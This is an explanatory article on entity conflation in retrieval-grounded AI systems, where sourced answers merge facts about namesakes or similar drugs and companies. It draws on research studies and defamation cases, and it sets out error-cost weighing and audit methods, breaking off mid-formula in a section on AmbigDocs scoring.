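# Entity conflation in retrieval-grounded AI: how sourced answers become false, and how to audit for it

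## How an answer can be sourced and still be about the wrong person or thing

Entity conflation is the presentation of information about two or more people, organisations, places, products or drugs as if it concerned one. It occurs in retrieval-grounded systems, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from the passages it finds, usually with citations. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, some passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a short biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first is the birth year of an American swimmer who won a silver medal at the 1956 Olympics, and the second is the year an American football player and coach died.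 The biography therefore describes a nonexistent man who died at about 34, although the swimmer lived to 86 and the coach to 76.

Each fact in that paragraph is true of some Dick Hanley, but a reader will assume they are all true of the same one. Checking the facts one at a time against the whole of Wikipedia cannot establish this, because it ignores which facts the paragraph attributes to the same man.

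### From question to cited answer

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline modelled on those that companies run, and its steps follow a typical order. Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into short passages, or chunks, and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to texts with similar content. When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and picks the nearest chunks. A second model, the reranker, compares each of these chunks with the question and reorders them. The top few go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Many systems also instruct the generator to cite the passage each sentence came from.

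Chiang and Lee used a simpler version without a reranker. They drew 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. On average, each name belonged to 4.6 entities. For each name, the retriever fetched five 100-word passages, which together covered about 2.2 different entities with that name. They prompted the model to write a biography from these passages only and to cite them. The prompt also included the article titles, with the words in parentheses that Wikipedia adds to tell namesakes apart, so the label "swimmer" was in the input when Llama wrote its composite Hanley.

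No step in this sequence checks whether two passages are about the same person. The retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and passages about either Hanley resemble a question about Dick Hanley. Whether the passages get merged then depends on the generator. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT that Chiang and Lee tested mostly wrote separate biographies from the same kind of input. The Hanley case therefore shows that a merge can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often newer models make this error.

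The words "grounded" and "cited" suggest more protection than this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 practitioners about what they wanted from such systems. Several said that grounding answers in retrieved documents reduces hallucination (content that the model makes up). Nine gave a rating of seven or more out of ten to transparency, defined as users being able to see the documents behind each part of an answer. So "grounded" is supposed to assure readers that the content came from the documents, and "cited" that they can check those documents. The Hanley dates did come from retrieved documents, and readers can look them up.

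*Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that answer business questions, distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. A response is faithful if the evidence available to the model supports its claims, and correct if it contains the expected answer. *Orbit AI* gives two ways a response can be faithful but incorrect: it offers information that is only partly supported, or it rightly acknowledges that evidence is missing and so leaves an answerable question unanswered. Users can see that the second kind of response contains no answer, but a conflated answer looks complete. Its citations help only readers who open several and compare the people they describe, because each source, read alone, supports the sentence that cites it.

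### Records, mentions and entities

Statisticians were working on this problem long before language models existed. Record linkage, also called entity resolution or de-duplication, is the task of deciding which records refer to the same entity when no reliable shared identifier exists. For example, an office might need to work out who appears on both of two lists that have no common ID number. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the foundations of record linkage to the 1940s and 1950s and list official statistics, medicine and human rights work among its uses.

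An entity is a particular person, organisation, place, product or drug in the world. A mention is one occurrence of a name or description that refers to an entity, and a record is a database entry that refers to one. In a retrieval-grounded system, passages take the place of records, but one passage may mention several entities.

Two records match if they refer to the same entity. A person or system judging this can make a false match, which treats records of two entities as records of one, or a missed match, which treats records of one entity as records of two. The Hanley biography results from a false match. A system would be making a missed match if it filed "Richard D. Hanley" and "Dick Hanley" as two swimmers, since both names refer to Richard Dennis Hanley. Its answer might then omit half of his career without saying anything untrue. A missed match can still be the worse error, for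 instance when the answer omits a safety warning because it was filed under a drug's brand name.

Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* that if records A and B refer to the same entity, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. Records therefore fall into clusters, one per entity, and a single wrong link can join two whole clusters. Once a system treats a passage about a swimmer and a passage about a footballer as being about the same man, it can draw on everything the collection holds about either man when it writes his biography.

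A shared name is an obvious but weak clue that two passages concern the same person. Binette and colleagues work with US patents granted since 1976, where the task is to identify which patents belong to the same inventor. Different inventors share names, and one inventor's name varies from patent to patent, so linkage software also looks at the patent's subject, co-inventors, employer and location. To measure how common shared names are, they define the homonymy rate as the share of entities in a collection that have the same name as at least one other entity, and a higher rate makes a shared name weaker evidence of a match.

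Suppose a name belongs to five people and a large collection holds equally many passages about each. Two random passages containing the name will be about the same person only roughly one time in five. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, which come close to this case. With an ordinary name in an ordinary collection, the two passages will more often be about the same person.

Larger databases make false matches more likely. Binette and colleagues give the example of one entity with ten records in a database of 1,000,010. Those ten records form 45 matching pairs among themselves and 10 million pairs with records about other entities. If only one in 100,000 of those 10 million pairs agreed on the name, there would be 100 plausible but false matches, compared with 45 true ones.

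Further evidence can separate namesakes, though some of it is weaker than it looks. The two Hanleys differ in middle name (Dennis and Edgar), birth year and sport. But both are connected to Evanston, Illinois, the swimmer's birthplace and the home of Northwestern University, where the coach worked. Record linkage turns such agreements and disagreements into a score. The problem disappears only when every record has a reliable identifier, and ordinary documents rarely have one. Two of the 13 practitioners whom Brehme and colleagues interviewed named the difficulty of telling whether two entries refer to one entity or just have similar names.

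### Three forms of conflation

**Merging namesakes**, as happened with Hanley, can involve more than two people. Wikipedia supports every fact in another biography that Chiang and Lee collected, but the facts are about three different people named John Hemming. The biography starts with the British historian of the Incas and the Amazon, then says he attended the second Hemming's grammar school and earned the third's physics degree at Oxford.

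A paragraph can cover several namesakes as long as the reader can tell them apart. In the same study, a paragraph on Joseph F. Smith covers a nineteenth-century church leader and then a Pennsylvania congressman, and makes clear that they are two men. Chiang and Lee's test compares the number of people a reader with no outside knowledge would find in the paragraph with the number of entities its facts come from. If the reader would find fewer, the paragraph has merged at least two of them.

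A system can confuse two people who share only a surname. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) tested three systems on 20 questions about US company filings, asking each question three times. Asked about Monica Lozano, one system listed companies including Mondelez and Ternium, whose filings concern Mariano and Santiago Lozano. Six of the 180 answers were classed as confident falsehoods, and all six confused people with the same surname. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is far newer than the ones Chiang and Lee tested, so the error is not limited to models from 2023. But all six falsehoods came from the system in which the model writes database queries. The system that searched passages produced none, partly because it declined to answer 39 times out of 60.

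**Substituting a similar entity** means answering a question about drug X with evidence about drug Y. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, describe how this can happen with official US drug labels. A search for tretinoin, an acne treatment, can return the label of a product that combines it with the antibiotic clindamycin. The colitis warnings on that label are there because of the clindamycin. They add that a retriever would also return this label, and an answer that warned tretinoin users about colitis could then cite an official document with tretinoin in its name.

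Retrieval can return passages about the wrong company even when the names don't overlap at all. When Amin asked the passage-search system what manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, the eight nearest passages came from other companies, including Entegris, Open Text and NVIDIA. All eight discussed supply-chain risk, but an embedding captures a passage's topic much better than whose risk it describes. Amin recorded no falsehood here, but the scoring looked for particular wrong names and wrong citations, so it would have missed an answer that reported another company's risk as Moderna's and cited nothing.

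The generator may also contribute to conflation. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that language models rely on the endings of drug names, which naming authorities standardise to indicate a drug's class. Models treated "dimicillin", a name the researchers made up, as an antibiotic, and they sometimes attributed the properties of one real drug to another with the same ending. The tests involved no retrieval, but it seems plausible that this reliance also makes a model more likely to accept a retrieved passage about a similarly named drug.

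**Confusing two people inside one document** can happen even when the search finds the right document. For example, if a judgment sentences one defendant to four years in prison and a co-defendant to five, an answer might swap the terms. Leung and colleagues recorded a similar error. When asked for the sentences of two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, their system answered that Ward had received four years and that Ruiz had the right to appeal within 30 days. The correct answer for Ruiz was five years. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the generator treating facts about the two defendants as related and combining them wrongly. Their question referred to the judgments of two courts, so the mix-up probably involved two documents, but a generator could make the same mistake with two defendants in one document.

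The forms can overlap. The clindamycin-tretinoin label, for example, leads to a substitution because it covers two drugs. For an auditor, the forms differ in whether a crude test will catch them. Searching each cited passage for the name in the question would expose the Moderna passages, but both Hanley articles, the combined drug label and any judgment with two defendants would pass. An entity-attribution check, which tests whether the cited passage is about the same entity as the question or answer, therefore has to do more than match names.

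### Errors that resemble conflation

Invented content has no source. Leung and colleagues asked their system for the medical history of a patient called K. Mendoza and got a description of Parkinson's disease, with tremors. The hospital record described someone who had been generally healthy before the illness in question, and the retrieved text never mentioned Parkinson's. Comparing an answer with its retrieved passages exposes this kind of error, and retrieval helps prevent it. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that a model without reference text hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions, and 16 of those hallucinations were drug interactions absent from the package insert. Supplying reference text cut the total to 10. Eight of those were interaction errors, mostly on prescriptions with more than two drugs, and the study suggests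 the model may extrapolate when the inserts of several drugs overlap. These results are consistent with the idea that reference text removes most invention but leaves some mix-ups, though ten cases are too few to settle it.

A citation can also fail to support its sentence even when both concern the right entity. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) collects pairs of claims in which one goes further than the evidence. For example, a source links the use of sodium valproate in pregnancy to a risk of neurodevelopmental disorders with the words "associated with", but the stronger claim changes this to "results in". A careful reader can find this kind of error by comparing the sentence with the cited passage. The same check would not reveal the error in the Hanley biography, because each sentence there matches its passage.

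An answer can also be false because it invents a connection between true facts about correctly identified things. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, and both the city and the mountain are correctly identified, but the "because" is false. Checking each fact separately would miss this error, just as it would miss conflation, but identifying entities more accurately would not prevent it.

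Finally, the source itself may be false. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!* (2025) gives the example of a user asking whether lemon cures cancer, for which an ordinary retriever may favour passages containing misinformation. An answer that accurately repeats such a passage is grounded, cited and wrong, and the remedy is to clean up the collection or rank its sources by reliability. Neither remedy would have prevented the error in the Hanley biography, because both of its sources were accurate. But if somebody publishes the merged biography and another system retrieves it, that system has a false source, and comparing its answer with the passage will no longer reveal that there were two men.

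## Weighing the harm of a wrong merge in law and in reported cases

Any rule for deciding whether two passages concern the same entity will produce some false matches and some missed ones. A stricter rule produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so an auditor has to decide how many missed matches are worth accepting to avoid one false match. Suppose that over 1,000 answers system A makes 4 false matches and 60 missed ones, while system B makes 12 false matches and 20 missed ones. System A is better only if a false match does more than five times as much harm as a missed one. The same ratio affects how much evidence a system should need before accepting a match and how an audit should score the system.

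Court cases and press reports contain the most detailed accounts of what false matches do to people, but they are a biased sample. Someone whom a search engine wrongly describes as a murderer has a strong reason to complain. If an answer leaves out half of a person's record, that person and the reader may never find out. The cases are therefore good evidence of how bad a false match can get, but weak evidence of how often false matches happen and almost no evidence about missed matches.

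### Convictions that belong to another man

The case most like the Hanley biography is Battle v. Microsoft. Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace business, sued in a federal court in Maryland in 2023. He alleged that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had summarised his career and then added that Battle had received an 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. That sentence was actually given to Jeffrey Leon Battle, an Oregon man who had tried to join the Taliban. The two first names differ only in the order of two letters. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether the summary was defamatory.

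In a similar case, Canadian newspapers reported in December 2025 that the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, because a Google AI Overview wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. (AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for Google's results page, with links to sources.) MacIsaac said the Overview seemed to draw on articles about another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised, but the concert had already fallen through.

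Keene v. Google involves two men with different surnames. James "Jimmy" Keene went to prison in the 1990s for a drug conspiracy, and the FBI offered him his freedom if he would befriend a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, and gather evidence against him. Keene's memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) lists four statements that Keene alleges appeared in AI Overviews in May and June 2025: that he was serving life without parole "for multiple convictions", that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women, that he had a conviction for drug trafficking, and that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Three of the statements appeared in response to a search for his net worth. Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

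The Butner statement fits Hall exactly, since he is serving life without parole at the federal prison complex there. The murder statement is true of neither man. Hall was convicted of kidnapping, and although he has confessed to many murders and then recanted, no court has convicted him of one. Judging from Hall's record, a merge with him explains the Butner statement well but the murder statement only in part, because the model seems to have invented convictions. Keene says Google apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

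Software that compares names would never pair "Keene" with "Hall". The two men are connected by a shared story, and almost any article about Keene's work for the FBI would mention both. Confusing them is like confusing two defendants in one judgment, except that Keene is known for helping to keep Hall in prison.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the case go forward on every statement except the one about drug trafficking. Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that an Overview described him as serving a life sentence in Butner on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained. Other statements that he dates to 2026 include "successful drug/gun dealer" and "former drug-dealing kingpin". These look like exaggerations of Keene's own past and show no sign of Hall, so an auditor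 should not count them as conflation even though they appear in the same lawsuit.

All this remains unproven. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove both that the statements were false and that Google acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His complaints to Google in 2025 are therefore important, and an operator may face greater liability for a merge that persists after a complaint than for one that nobody has reported.

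### Two publishers and a warning about another business

The Munich case has gone further, because the court there issued an order. In January 2026, searches for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete suggested, produced AI Overviews that began by answering yes. The Overviews then described subscription traps, bills after phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes. The publisher and a subsidiary, which publishes as GeraMond, argued that this information was about other companies they had no connection to.

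On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), largely agreed. The first source listed, a law firm's warning article, did not mention the publishers. No linked page connected them with the business or accused them of switching names with it. The court concluded that the connection was Google's own statement, which its AI had produced by evaluating and combining other people's pages.

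Google said it could not know whether the firms were unconnected. It also produced customer reviews and forum posts about the publishers themselves, with complaints about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders, and changing names and web addresses. The court still prohibited eight of the ten statements that the parent company had listed and seven of the subsidiary's nine. The reviews matter to an auditor because one sentence of an Overview could rest on a real complaint about the right publisher while the next rested on a warning about someone else. An auditor who assigns the whole answer to one entity will misjudge one of those sentences.

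The publishers sent a warning letter on 2 February. By their account, a search eight days later still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business that appears in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to revision through machine learning. The new text shows that the system could distinguish between the firms.

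LG München I also noticed that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the statement. Conflation makes this problem especially serious. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious merge might have nobody to hold responsible. Asking the websites for corrections doesn't help either when every source is accurate about its own subject, because there is nothing to correct.

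The order is an interim injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. A Google spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, discusses a second German ruling alongside this one. The case, before LG Berlin II (2026), is a dispute under EU trade mark law about AI texts and "dupes", products that imitate a brand. The applicant argued that Google profits when those texts, or the search results attached to them, lead users to sellers of dupes. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone treating two companies as one, so the ruling adds little to the evidence on conflation, though it may matter a good deal for the liability of search engines.

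### Disclaimers, links and the reader's ability to check

Google's defences in Illinois and Munich overlap, and any operator of a system that cites its sources would probably reach for the same ones.

Google told the Illinois court that every AI Overview carries a warning that it "may include mistakes", so readers would not take its contents as fact. Judge Durkin did not decide whether such a warning would be enough. No disclaimer appeared in the complaint or its exhibits, and Keene said his lawyer's test searches had shown none. Whether the warning appeared is a factual dispute for a later stage.

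Disclaimers helped the defendant in Walters v. OpenAI, a 2025 case in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. He had seen it invent things before, he had agreed to terms that warned of incorrect output, and some of its responses stated that it could not provide what he wanted. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact. Judge Durkin thought an ordinary Google search was different, because someone who looks up a person's net worth wants facts and has had no such series of warnings. So a disclaimer seems to protect an operator best when the reader has many other reasons to doubt the output. A single standard disclaimer beneath a confidently worded answer is much weaker evidence that readers doubted it.

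Google also argued that readers could open the links. In Illinois it called Overviews a "starting point" from which users could "dig deeper". The judge, quoted in Reason, answered that citations have the opposite effect because they suggest that the Overview summarises verifiable facts and that nobody needs to research further. A reader would discover the contradiction only by opening the Wikipedia article, which many readers have no reason to do.

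LG München I held that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it through further research, even if users can compare an Overview with its links and know they should. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages that make complete sense without the article inside. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link. That argument is hard to answer, and an operator who wants to rely on user checking ought at least to measure how many users check.

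Both courts had in mind a reader who opens a link and finds the mistake. In the Hanley biography, each linked source would support the sentence that cites it, so the argument that users can check the sources is weaker for a merge of namesakes than for the errors these courts considered.

The Munich court also said that Google could check an Overview by comparing it with the pages it came from. That works only if the check establishes which business each page is about. The Overview would have passed a check that only looked for a mention of subscription traps, because the source did warn about them.

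### Invented and planted statements

Some false statements about real people do not come from a merge, and two other cases from 2026 show why an auditor should separate these from merges. Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. He alleges that Google's AI tools fabricated the statements "from whole cloth" and invented sources for them. In July the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The court accepted his allegations as true only for that ruling, and Google did not contend that the statements were true.

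The harm Starbuck describes is at least as serious as Keene's, but it needs a different remedy. If the sources are invented, a program that tries to open them will expose the problem, and matching people more accurately would not help. Counting his case as conflation would make false matches look more common, and better matching more useful, than they are.

In the other case, the FBI alleges that Daejon Love posed as a receiver for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court papers, search engines and AI sometimes returned results confirming that he was a 49ers player, because of his own false posts on social media. Love also appears to have posted screenshots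 of one such AI Overview.

The court papers describe planted claims, not a merge with a real player. The posts were about Love, so an entity-attribution check would pass them, and the error should be classed as a false source. Checking his name against the team's official roster would have been more useful. But deliberate merges are also possible, since a person can publish pages that tie their own name to someone else's achievements, or a rival's name to someone else's scandal. Because these people choose the names and facts, their false matches will tend to be the profitable or damaging ones. An auditor who estimates average harm from accidental errors will therefore underestimate it for a system that reads pages anyone can write.

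### The older law on matching by name

US law has dealt with false matches in credit reports for decades. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person the report concerns. A report that accurately describes someone else's debts therefore fails the standard. But the duty concerns procedures, so an error alone does not prove a violation. Courts have weighed the potential harm of an inaccuracy against the burden of preventing it, which is close to the comparison an auditor has to make.

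The best-known case is TransUnion v. Ramirez, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a service that alerted businesses when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after receiving such an alert, and his wife bought it instead.

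TransUnion argued that its alerts were not false, because they called a customer only a "potential match". The Court rejected the argument, seeing little difference in harm between being called a potential terrorist and being called a terrorist. This is probably the closest the older law comes to today's argument about disclaimers.

However, TransUnion won on another point. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people, and the company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the matching. The misleading alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. An audit can make the same distinction by counting wrong merges in an index separately from wrong merges in answers that people read. Those in the index still deserve repair, because any later question may bring them into an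 answer.

Ramirez also shows that the two errors can harm different people. US businesses may not deal with anyone on the government's list and face penalties if they do, so TransUnion's customers worried about missed matches, while false matches mainly harmed people like Ramirez. A company that sets its matching rule by asking its customers will accept too many false matches. The jury awarded more than $60 million over the false matches, or about $7,300 for each person in the lawsuit. Most of that was punitive damages, and an appeals court reduced the award before the Supreme Court narrowed the case.

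Later in 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in an advisory opinion that matching by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the Act. It pointed out that surnames are less varied among Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans (in the previous section's terms, their homonymy rate is higher), so name-only matching produces more false matches for them. The Bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. An auditor can no longer cite it as current guidance, but the withdrawal did not change the Act or the court decisions under it.

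The Act applies to companies that supply reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. An AI product for screening tenants could well fall under it, but a general search summary probably would not. Even so, the Act offers a sensible minimum standard for any system that answers questions about people, namely that a shared name should not be enough to attach a conviction to someone.

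### Error costs by use

None of these cases gives a numerical ratio between the two errors, because none measures a missed match. They do suggest that the ratio depends most on which fact gets attached to the wrong entity. A wrong birth year did the dead Hanleys little harm, but MacIsaac lost a concert within days over a sex offence wrongly attributed to him. An auditor should therefore set the ratio by type of claim as well as by product, and give crimes and sanctions some of the highest ratios.

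A missed match can also be less harmful than it seems if the answer includes a warning that it may be incomplete, or that it is unclear whether two people found in the sources are the same person. The reader then knows to look further. An omission without a warning is worse, especially when the reader will take the absence of bad news as good news, as an employer checking a job applicant might.

The courts' focus on false matches could mislead an auditor most in medicine. If a system attributes clindamycin's colitis warning to a tretinoin-only cream, a patient may worry or go without a useful treatment. If it misses a real warning because the document uses a brand name, the patient may take something dangerous. But a false match can be just as dangerous when it attributes one drug's dose or safety reassurance to another. In company research, the harm depends largely on who sees the answer.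 An analyst who reads the sources may notice another firm's lawsuit in a draft, but the Munich publishers had no such protection. The last column of the table gives starting judgements, which an auditor should adjust after asking the people each error would affect.

| Use | A false match | A missed match | Which is usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People search | Attaches someone else's conviction to a person, who may lose a job, a loan or a booking | Leaves out a real conviction or sanction, and the reader trusts a clean result | The false match, by a wide margin for accusations |
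| Medicine | Supplies another drug's dose, warning or reassurance, or another patient's history | Hides a warning or an allergy recorded under another name | Neither in general; a missed warning can be the worse error |
| Company research | Attributes another firm's fraud, lawsuit or risk to the company | Omits a subsidiary's debts or lawsuits | The false match if the answer is public; closer to equal if an analyst checks the sources |

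## Finding the stage at which entities get merged

The repair depends on where the merge happened, so an auditor needs a more specific explanation than the unknown error Google reportedly blamed in Keene's case. If the index has already combined two people's records, a better prompt cannot separate them. Rebuilding the index wastes money if the model mixes up passages that were clearly labelled when they reached it.

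The auditor should start with the operator's logs. For each answer, these should contain the text of every chunk as the system stored it, the document it came from, the passages the retriever returned, the full prompt and the answer, along with every query if the system searches more than once. These records can show that passages about two people were present at some stage. To show that the stage caused the merge, the auditor has to change only that stage and run the question again.

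### Chunks that lose their subject

A biography typically gives its subject's full name near the top and then uses "he" or "she". If the system cuts the article into 100-word chunks, many later chunks won't contain the words that distinguish one Dick Hanley from the other, and some won't contain the name at all.

The evidence that this causes merges is indirect. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of context in the short snippets in Google's search results. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different parts of Toyota's history, such as separate divisions and the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore extracted longer segments from the web pages. They did not measure how often a missing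 subject leads to a merged answer, and a search snippet is shorter than most chunks, but splitting documents for an index can drop the same kind of information.

The problem is probably worse in company filings than in biographies. In Amin's collection, the average section on business risks is about 117,000 characters long and became roughly a hundred chunks. Companies tend to call themselves "we" in these sections, so a chunk from the middle may never name the company. Amin's system printed the company's name beside each chunk it passed to the model, but the search compared only embeddings of the chunk's text.

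A stored chunk that doesn't identify its subject suggests that splitting the document contributed to the merge. To check, the auditor can show the chunk, without its title, to somebody who hasn't seen the document and ask who it is about. If that person can't tell, the auditor can add the document's title to every chunk, rebuild the index and ask the original question again. If the merge disappears, the splitting was at least partly responsible.

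### Graph nodes that combine two entities

Some systems also build a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations such as "born in". A language model reads each chunk and lists its entities and relations. A later step merges the entities judged to be the same into a single node and joins their descriptions. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two popular systems, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG, match entities by simply comparing their names as strings of characters.

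They mainly complain that string matching misses matches. "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish term for the same thing all stay separate nodes. But string matching can also make false matches. Two men listed as "Dick Hanley" would share a node, and its description would mix their lives before anyone asked a question.

Zheng and colleagues argue that switching merging off, as a cautious operator might want to, would defeat the purpose of the graph. Without merging, each chunk contributes its own small group of nodes, with no links between groups. Searching such a graph amounts to picking separate pieces of text, which an ordinary retriever already does. Any advantage of the graph must therefore come from the connections that merging creates.

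This argument seems right that some merging is unavoidable when a language model extracts a graph from text, but the merging doesn't have to be by name. Amin's graph kept people apart by the identifier that the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives each filer, and the system built on it produced no confident falsehoods. The graph did much worse where the filings gave no identifier. To link subsidiaries to companies that file their own reports, Amin had to match names, and found only 246 links for 200,869 subsidiaries. Amin calls this coverage thin and counts it as a limitation of the results, though most subsidiaries probably don't file separately, so the figure doesn't show how many matches were missed.

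An auditor should be careful with evidence that heavy merging improves answers. Zheng and colleagues removed 40% of the entities in each graph by default, then had a language model compare answers from the original and reduced graphs. The reduced graphs won most comparisons. With LightRAG on questions about agriculture, for example, they won 57.6% of the time on overall quality. The other criteria were comprehensiveness, diversity and "empowerment", and none of the four specifically tests whether a fact is about the right entity. On two of the four datasets, performance held up even after 70% of entities were removed, when the method also merges entities with "only marginal semantic similarity". Zheng and colleagues conclude that graph systems can tolerate some excessive merging, but the judge may also have failed to detect it. The judge gave lower ratings to answers from graphs with random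 merges, so it can detect some damage, but nobody counted false matches.

The fixed percentage is itself a problem, because a rule that removes 40% of a graph's entities must make false matches if only 10% are duplicates.

Comparing entities by their neighbours in the graph also risks matching entities that are related but distinct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Large Language Models" and "Pretrained Language Models", which may become candidates for a match because both link to "GPU". By this test, the two Hanleys' shared link to Evanston would count towards a match.

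In the logs, a falsely merged node often contains facts that can't all be true of one person, such as two birth dates, or draws on documents with different subjects. Some systems remove this evidence. The direct merging that Zheng and colleagues describe joins the descriptions and summarises the result if it gets too long, so the operator should keep the originals. In *MemGraphRAG* (2026), Wu, Xiang and colleagues have one AI agent look for conflicting facts and another resolve them. They describe three kinds of conflict: facts that exclude each other, facts from different times and facts at different levels of detail. Two true facts about two namesakes would look like the first kind, so an agent might delete one and leave a node that looks consistent but still mixes two people. Their method also merges duplicate entities that chunk-by-chunk extraction leaves scattered across the graph, so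 it may well reduce missed matches.

To test whether the graph caused a merge, the auditor can keep the matched entities as separate nodes, connect them with a "synonym" link and ask the question again. If the answer now distinguishes them, the combined node probably caused the merge. Zheng and colleagues found that combining nodes often gave better answers than linking them, so an operator may not want to keep the nodes separate after the test.

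### Searches that return several people

Entities can get merged even when the index is perfect, because the search returns passages about namesakes together. To detect this in the logs, the auditor should count the different entities among the retrieved passages by document title or identifier, since counting by name would treat the Hanleys as one man.

An audit of a small trial collection may miss this problem in the live product. Amin's question about Moderna's supply chain worked when the collection held a single month of filings. Once the collection grew to 508,714 chunks from 5,210 companies, the search returned only other companies' passages.

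To test this, the auditor picks passages about the right entity by hand, or restricts the search to that entity's documents, and leaves the prompt and the model unchanged. Amin's comparison comes close to this. On questions about one named company's risks, the passage-search system passed 3 of 15 attempts, while a system that first looked up the company and then fetched its filings by identifier passed all 15. Most of the failures were missing citations, so the result shows that the search often failed to find the right company's text, but not that the model merged anything.

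Where the model writes a database query instead, as in the system behind Amin's surname mix-ups, the sign is a set of results with more than one personal identifier. In the same experiment, after Amin described the database's naming rules more fully to all the systems, the query-writing one refused fewer questions but made more false statements, so an auditor should repeat the test after any improvement that reduces refusals. Four of the five questions of this type produced a falsehood on some attempts but not on others, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, so one clean run is weak evidence that the system handles a question safely.

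### Models that merge labelled passages

The generator can combine people even when it is clear whom each passage is about, as Llama did with the Hanleys. Lee, Ye and Choi tested this in *AmbigDocs* (2024) with 36,098 questions covering 102,624 entities, again drawn from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. For each shared name, they looked for two 100-word passages about different namesakes that had a run of four to nine words in common, a sign that the passages covered similar topics. A language model then wrote a question with a different answer in each passage, and another step looked for further answers in passages about the remaining namesakes. The questions have 2.92 answers on average. In a manual check of 100 questions, 4% had a wrong answer, and in 2% a single passage discussed more than one of the namesakes. For example, the passage about Francisco Prestes Maia also mentions a building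 called Prestes Maia, so even a correct title would not show which of them each sentence describes.

The prompt gave the model the passages in random order, each with its article title, and told it to answer from them alone. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five types:

- **Complete:** every answer, each with the namesake it belongs to.
- **Partial:** some of the answers, each with its namesake.
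- **Ambiguous:** one answer, without saying which namesake it is about.
- **Merged:** several answers, without telling the namesakes apart.
- **No answer:** the model declines.

One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930. GPT-4 gave both men's names and dates, which is a complete answer. Mistral-7b gave only Felix Grundy's, which is a partial answer. Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates but called him just "Senator Grundy", which is ambiguous. Llama2-7b wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, merging the two men into one who served twice, a century apart.

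To score answers like these, Lee and colleagues defined entity-answer recall:

EAR = (1/m) × Σ R(entityᵢ, y) × R(answerᵢ, y)

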